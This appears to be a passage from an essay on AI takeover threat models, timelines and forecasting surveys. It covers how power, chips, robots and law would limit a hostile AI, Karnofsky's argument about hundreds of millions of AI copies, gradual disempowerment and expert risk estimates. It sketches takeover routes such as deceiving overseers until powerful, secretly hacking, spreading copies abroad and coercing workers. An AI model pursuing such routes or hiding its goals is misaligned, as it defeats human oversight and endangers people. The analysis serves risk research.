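**Drug approval** delays the benefits of AI because honest companies wait for permission to sell medicines. An AI seeking control would not need to sell any. If it wanted to make a dangerous virus, it would not apply for a license, and it could skip the years of trials that show whether a product is safe. Physical limits, such as the lack of a factory, would still constrain it because they don't depend on obedience.

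**Consumer habit** slows economic growth from AI because AI cannot raise the productivity of people who ignore it. A takeover could bypass these people, since an AI that controlled a few data centers, banks and weapons would not need everyone else to use it. Habit gives more protection against a gradual takeover, in which people hand over so much of the economy to AI that they can no longer take it back. Slower adoption would leave an AI with fewer systems to turn against people, and would make it easier for people to live without AI if they had to switch it off.

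**Slow experiments** delay new technology for everyone. In Jones's model, a few slow steps can hold back research as a whole. Cells grow at the same speed for a hostile AI as for a drug company, and the AI might also have to hide its laboratory. A takeover that depends on untested inventions is therefore much less likely to work the first time. But an attacker can choose a plan that needs few experiments, such as breaking into computers, where tests take seconds, or using weapons that already exist.

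**A shortage of robots** limits both the economy and an AI that wanted to manage without people. Someone has to repair power lines, unload ships and replace broken parts. An AI that killed or drove away the people who do this work before it had enough robots would soon stop running. But an AI could take control and keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labor. A shortage of robots is therefore a strong obstacle to human extinction but a weaker one to the loss of human control.

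**Dependence on human-run power and chip supply** does little to delay AI's economic effects as long as people are willing to sell both. It may be the most important limit in the table on a takeover, because people could refuse to supply them. Cutting off electricity would work faster than cutting off chips, since most data centers would stop within days if they lost outside power and fuel deliveries for their generators.

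Cutting off an AI's supply of new chips would limit it more slowly. If 10% of its chips failed each year, it would still have about half of them after six or seven years. That might be long enough to build a chip factory, though making advanced chips requires machines and materials from many countries.

Either lever works only if people notice the danger and agree to act. Cutting power to the data centers that run hospitals and payments would do serious harm, and the harm grows as society relies more on AI. An AI could also spread copies across several countries, or win the protection of a government that thought it was gaining an ally. The diffusion of AI would gradually weaken this limit without anyone removing it.

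**Computing capacity** limits how many AI systems can run at once. According to Lichtenberg, companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026 and still can't get everything they want. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centers have pushed up the price of memory chips. Alexander thinks a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow AI progress.

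Expanding the workforce with AI takes far more computing capacity than plotting a takeover. Suppose the world could run 10 million copies of an AI, each doing one person's work, in an economy with a billion office workers. The copies would add only 1% to the office workforce, but if 1% of them secretly worked on breaking into computers, that would be 100,000 hackers. Scarce computing capacity helps prevent a takeover mainly by slowing AI research and by making stolen capacity easier to notice.

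**Legal authority** delays economic impact wherever the law requires a person to sign a contract, treat a patient or approve a loan. As with drug approval, the law's wording would not stop an AI that ignored it. But legal authority, unlike drug approval, works through other people's obedience. A bank that checks large transfers blocks thieves as well as honest customers, and soldiers can refuse orders from anyone whose authority they don't recognize.

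Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on controls of this kind. They recommend giving each AI access only to what its task requires, adding automatic shutoffs, and having it prove reliable in minor work before it gets a role in major decisions. If a robot sent to buy paperclips tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down before anyone let it run a company. An AI that understood this might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside their systems and use other AIs to help catch it. They may be right, but against such an AI, these controls depend on people's ability to detect deception.

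The law also gives little protection when someone with authority acts for the AI. If a president let an AI write every order and signed them all, soldiers would have no obvious reason to disobey. But as long as organizations need human staff, those staff can ask questions, leak documents or refuse to help. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Replacing staff with AI would save money, but it would also remove this protection.

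### Time to prepare, or a false sense of safety

Slow diffusion gives people time to strengthen the limits that could stop a takeover. Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Governments could use the years before AI runs much of the economy to secure power grids, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and make sure people can still do essential work themselves.

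Gradual use could also bring useful warnings. Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance that, before it is too late to stop a hostile AI, a disaster or near-disaster will frighten people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. An AI with some responsibility but poor judgment might reveal its intentions while people could still stop it. If people instead kept AI away from important systems until it seemed flawless, the first AI able to cause such a disaster might also be clever enough to wait until they couldn't.

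Slow diffusion can also hide how capable AI has become. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite this as evidence of slow diffusion, but it also means that nearly all users were judging AI by weaker models than the ones they could have chosen.

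Profit figures can mislead in the same way. The share of companies reporting that AI affected their profit barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while AI went from winning high-school mathematics contests to solving open research problems. A company may earn nothing extra from AI just because its staff and procedures have not caught up. To use the extra time well, governments would have to test directly what the most capable models can do, including unreleased ones.

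## Where timelines and risk come apart

People would still disagree about the danger of AI even if tests measured its abilities perfectly. Some fear a takeover by AI no smarter than humans, while others expect AI far smarter than humans and worry little about it. People who think the returns to intelligence are high tend to expect short timelines and high risk, but there are serious arguments for each combination that departs from this pattern.

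### Takeover by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He considered whether AIs with roughly human abilities would win if they worked together to overthrow humanity, setting aside the question of why they would try.

Karnofsky's answer relies on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. A copy then uses about 3 × 10^21 calculations a year, so the computing power that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year. His own estimate was several hundred million, which is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then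 earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

These AIs are dangerous because of how much thinking they do in total, as with Smith's million copies of a human-level researcher. Individually, none of them achieves more by thinking than a skilled person would. Karnofsky assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036 and noted that a later date would only make the numbers larger, so on this argument a long timeline doesn't make people safer.

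Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the AIs working together. He also treats numbers as strength, although Cortés and Afonso won while vastly outnumbered. And the AIs would start without property or weapons. He expects them to recruit human allies, or to deceive the companies whose computers they run on, but both would require a very large group to keep a secret. He makes a convincing case that human-level AI could be enough for a takeover, but gives little basis for estimating how likely one is.

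### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a series of small improvements in AI could cause people to permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even without superhuman AI or a coordinated attack. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want.

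If people handed over 5% of their remaining important decisions to AI each year, they would have given up half of their important decisions after about 14 years and 90% after 45, though no single year would have to look alarming. Patel's prediction that automated firms will outcompete everyone else also doesn't require an AI that outthinks the world. One reader of his essay accepted the prediction but thought it shouldn't reassure anyone, because AIs can communicate with one another more easily than with people.

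*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This could be a weakness, because people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time and might use them to restrict AI. But a country that did so could fall behind its rivals, which would give its government a reason to resist restrictions.

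The share of output that goes to workers is a rough sign of people's economic influence. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked several groups to forecast this share for the United States. The median economist expected it to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% if AI progressed rapidly. AI experts expected 40% with rapid progress. If these forecasts are right, workers will lose some of their economic influence by 2050 but keep much of it.

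### Large returns without a takeover

An AI that could easily outthink humanity would be much less dangerous if its goals matched people's. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, held a view of this kind in 2025. He expected AI to push US economic growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, but he noted that AI systems' mistakes did not look like those in older theories of AI risk, in which a machine destroys the world in pursuit of some trivial goal. He took this as a hint that the systems were picking up some ordinary good sense. This is weak evidence because, as Christiano pointed out, an AI that was hiding its goals would also behave well.

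Hostile AI would also be less dangerous if other AIs of similar ability opposed it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes a forecasting study of 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, all given aliases. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, "Stella", one of the concerned group, replied that most stories about AI killing everyone require it to be much smarter than all other agents, including other AIs. If progress is gradual, many AIs might be nearly as capable as the best one, and they might have good reasons to defend the existing order.

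Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs does not help people if the AIs share goals that conflict with human ones. Suppose there are ten equally capable AIs, each with a 20% chance of being hostile. If these chances are independent, at least one AI is hostile with 89% probability, but most are hostile with only 0.6% probability. If all ten have the same flaw or none does, the chance that most are hostile rises to 20%. Having many AIs therefore protects people less when the AIs are similar, and companies that copy one another's training methods may also copy the mistakes in them.

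Large economic returns might even be a good sign. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates of AI risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower, and four said the same. The eight included six of the eleven concerned participants. Stella reasoned that such growth would mean people had found a way to control very powerful AI. Others thought that AI useful enough to produce such growth could also do great harm.

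### When capable AI is the hard part

Someone can expect large returns from capable AI but think that building it will take a long time. In 2025, for example, Barnett's colleague Ege Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5%. Karger and colleagues report that he and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier estimated that if someone built AI that could broadly replace human labor, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 would be about 50%.

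Erdil thought the difficult part was everyday competence, such as making sensible plans, handling objects and noticing one's own mistakes. People vary little in how well they walk or pick things up, compared with how well they play chess. This suggests that the everyday skills were refined over a long period of evolution, so they may be harder to engineer. Erdil learned little about these skills from AI's success in mathematics, although that success came sooner than he expected and was one reason he shortened his timeline from about 40 years.

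Erdil and Barnett agreed that AI would affect the economy mainly by automating a huge number of ordinary tasks, and less by reasoning brilliantly about science. This fits Jones's finding that the breadth of what AI can do matters more than its brilliance. Their timelines differed because Barnett expected developers to solve the remaining problems with more computing power and better training, while Erdil expected new problems to appear.

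Erdil complained that nobody could plot a clear trend in AI's ability to act independently. There is now something close to one for software. METR measures the longest tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Progress on software tasks has been fast, but it doesn't show that AI can do other kinds of work independently, such as running a warehouse.

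People who believe the returns to intelligence are high can also be very uncertain about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they consider its arrival date much harder to predict than the outcome.

### Capable AI and ordinary growth

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite combination, in which capable AI arrives early but has modest effects because people adopt it slowly. Many economists seem to agree. Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, writes prize-worthy books, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It must also do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

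Economists gave an average probability of 61% to either the "rapid" level or the "moderate" one. Yet even at the rapid level, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year, which would double it in about 20 years. Some models of AI predict growth of around 30% a year, which would double it in under three. No group in the survey had a median forecast close to 30%.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how likely rapid progress was. Either kind of disagreement can separate forecasts. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2% with slow AI progress and 3.5% with rapid progress, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 60%. Their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 2.9%. Now suppose they agree on a 40% chance of rapid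 progress and still expect 2% growth with slow progress, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other 8%. Their forecasts are then 2.4% and 4.4%. The experts' disagreement fits Cotra's view that people now disagree mainly about what happens after capable AI arrives.

These forecasts show what economists believe, but no economist has seen an economy with such AI. They were also much less sure than the 3.5% figure implies, since their pooled answers gave a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would exceed 8.4% at the rapid level. Economists have good data on how past technologies spread, but it may not apply to a technology that can do the work of spreading itself.

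### What the forecasters disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why thoughtful people disagree so strongly about AI risk. Nine of their eleven skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI. For eight weeks in 2023, both groups read, debated online and joined video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

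The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments' growing interest in AI rather than to anything the skeptics had said. The table shows the groups' median answers to this and other questions.

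| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or lasting collapse because of AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
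| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics and the concerned group agreed almost exactly on whether AI would outthink people in most fields this century, yet their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about what such AI would achieve. The skeptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that companies might not use the AI widely. They still thought AI was dangerous in the long run, but they spread the danger over a thousand years, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

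The researchers identified four beliefs behind the disagreement. Two are closely related to returns to intelligence: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, and whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The other two are how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society will respond. A person could therefore change their mind about returns and still have good reasons to be as worried or calm as before.

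The participants also looked for events before 2031 that would bring the groups closer together. The best candidate was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. In one typical pair, a skeptic put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned participant would become much more worried and the gap would widen to about 30 percentage points; otherwise it would narrow to about 19. Both thought a positive finding unlikely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by only about 5% on average.

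Questions about short-term economic growth and about AI solving new mathematical problems would have done even less to narrow the disagreement between the concerned participants and the skeptics. The mathematical results of 2026 were therefore not the kind of evidence these participants expected to settle their argument. The question of whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates would probably have widened the disagreement. If they did, the median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic would not have changed theirs.

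### Larger surveys

A study of 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't show what experts in general believe. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier put the date at 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But when the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Because these forecasts shift by decades with the wording of the question, they are a weak basis for judging how timelines relate to anything else.

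Of these researchers, 1,321 also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard had a mean of 50.5% before it began, which shows how much an estimate can depend on who turns up. (AI Impacts, which runs the researcher survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.)

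In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and expected it in 2047. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, so doubts about AI risk evidently don't require a later date for AGI.

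*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed experts on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly enough to match the best people across mental and physical work by then. These experts associated faster progress with greater risk, but even in the rapid scenario they typically thought such a catastrophe was unlikely.

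The same panel was sharply divided about AI's abilities. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge solved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 with Anthropic's internal AI models. This is a reason to trust the more skeptical experts less on AI's abilities, but it does not show who is right about AI's effects.

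Short timelines and high estimates of risk appear together in some groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a sample of forecasters in which half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI notes that such views are common among people who work on AI safety. These figures describe the whole group, so they don't show whether the people with the shortest timelines were also the most worried.

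### What a correlation would show

None of these studies directly asked people how much more an agent achieves by thinking better, though some came close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions designed around the idea that AI could speed up its own development. Earlier surveys in Grace's series asked some researchers whether AI that did nearly all research could greatly accelerate technological progress. Comparing the forecasts for slow and rapid progress shows how much growth and risk people expect more capable AI to add, but the rapid scenario also includes excellent robots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

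If a survey found that people with short timelines saw more risk, a belief in high returns to intelligence might explain both views, but short timelines could also raise estimates of risk by themselves. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly attributed the extra risk from rapid progress to governments and society having less time to adapt. Someone could accept this and still think that the returns to intelligence are modest.

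A person's general outlook could also affect both their timeline and their estimate of risk, even if they have no particular view about returns to intelligence. In the 2023 study, the skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

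Beliefs about timelines and takeover can also be correlated because people learn from those around them. Suppose there are two communities of equal size. In one, 80% of members expect AI soon and 80% fear a takeover. In the other, both figures are 20%. Within each community, the two beliefs are unrelated. Across both communities, however, 68% of those who expect AI soon would fear a takeover, compared with 32% of the rest. Real communities may well influence people in this way, since both groups in the 2023 study said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

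An experiment could separate these explanations better than another survey. Researchers could show a random half of the participants new evidence about the returns to intelligence, such as results on how far better planning reduces the need for laboratory tests, and check whether both their timelines and their estimates of risk changed. If only the timelines changed, beliefs about the returns to intelligence would matter less to people's fears than both sides tend to assume.
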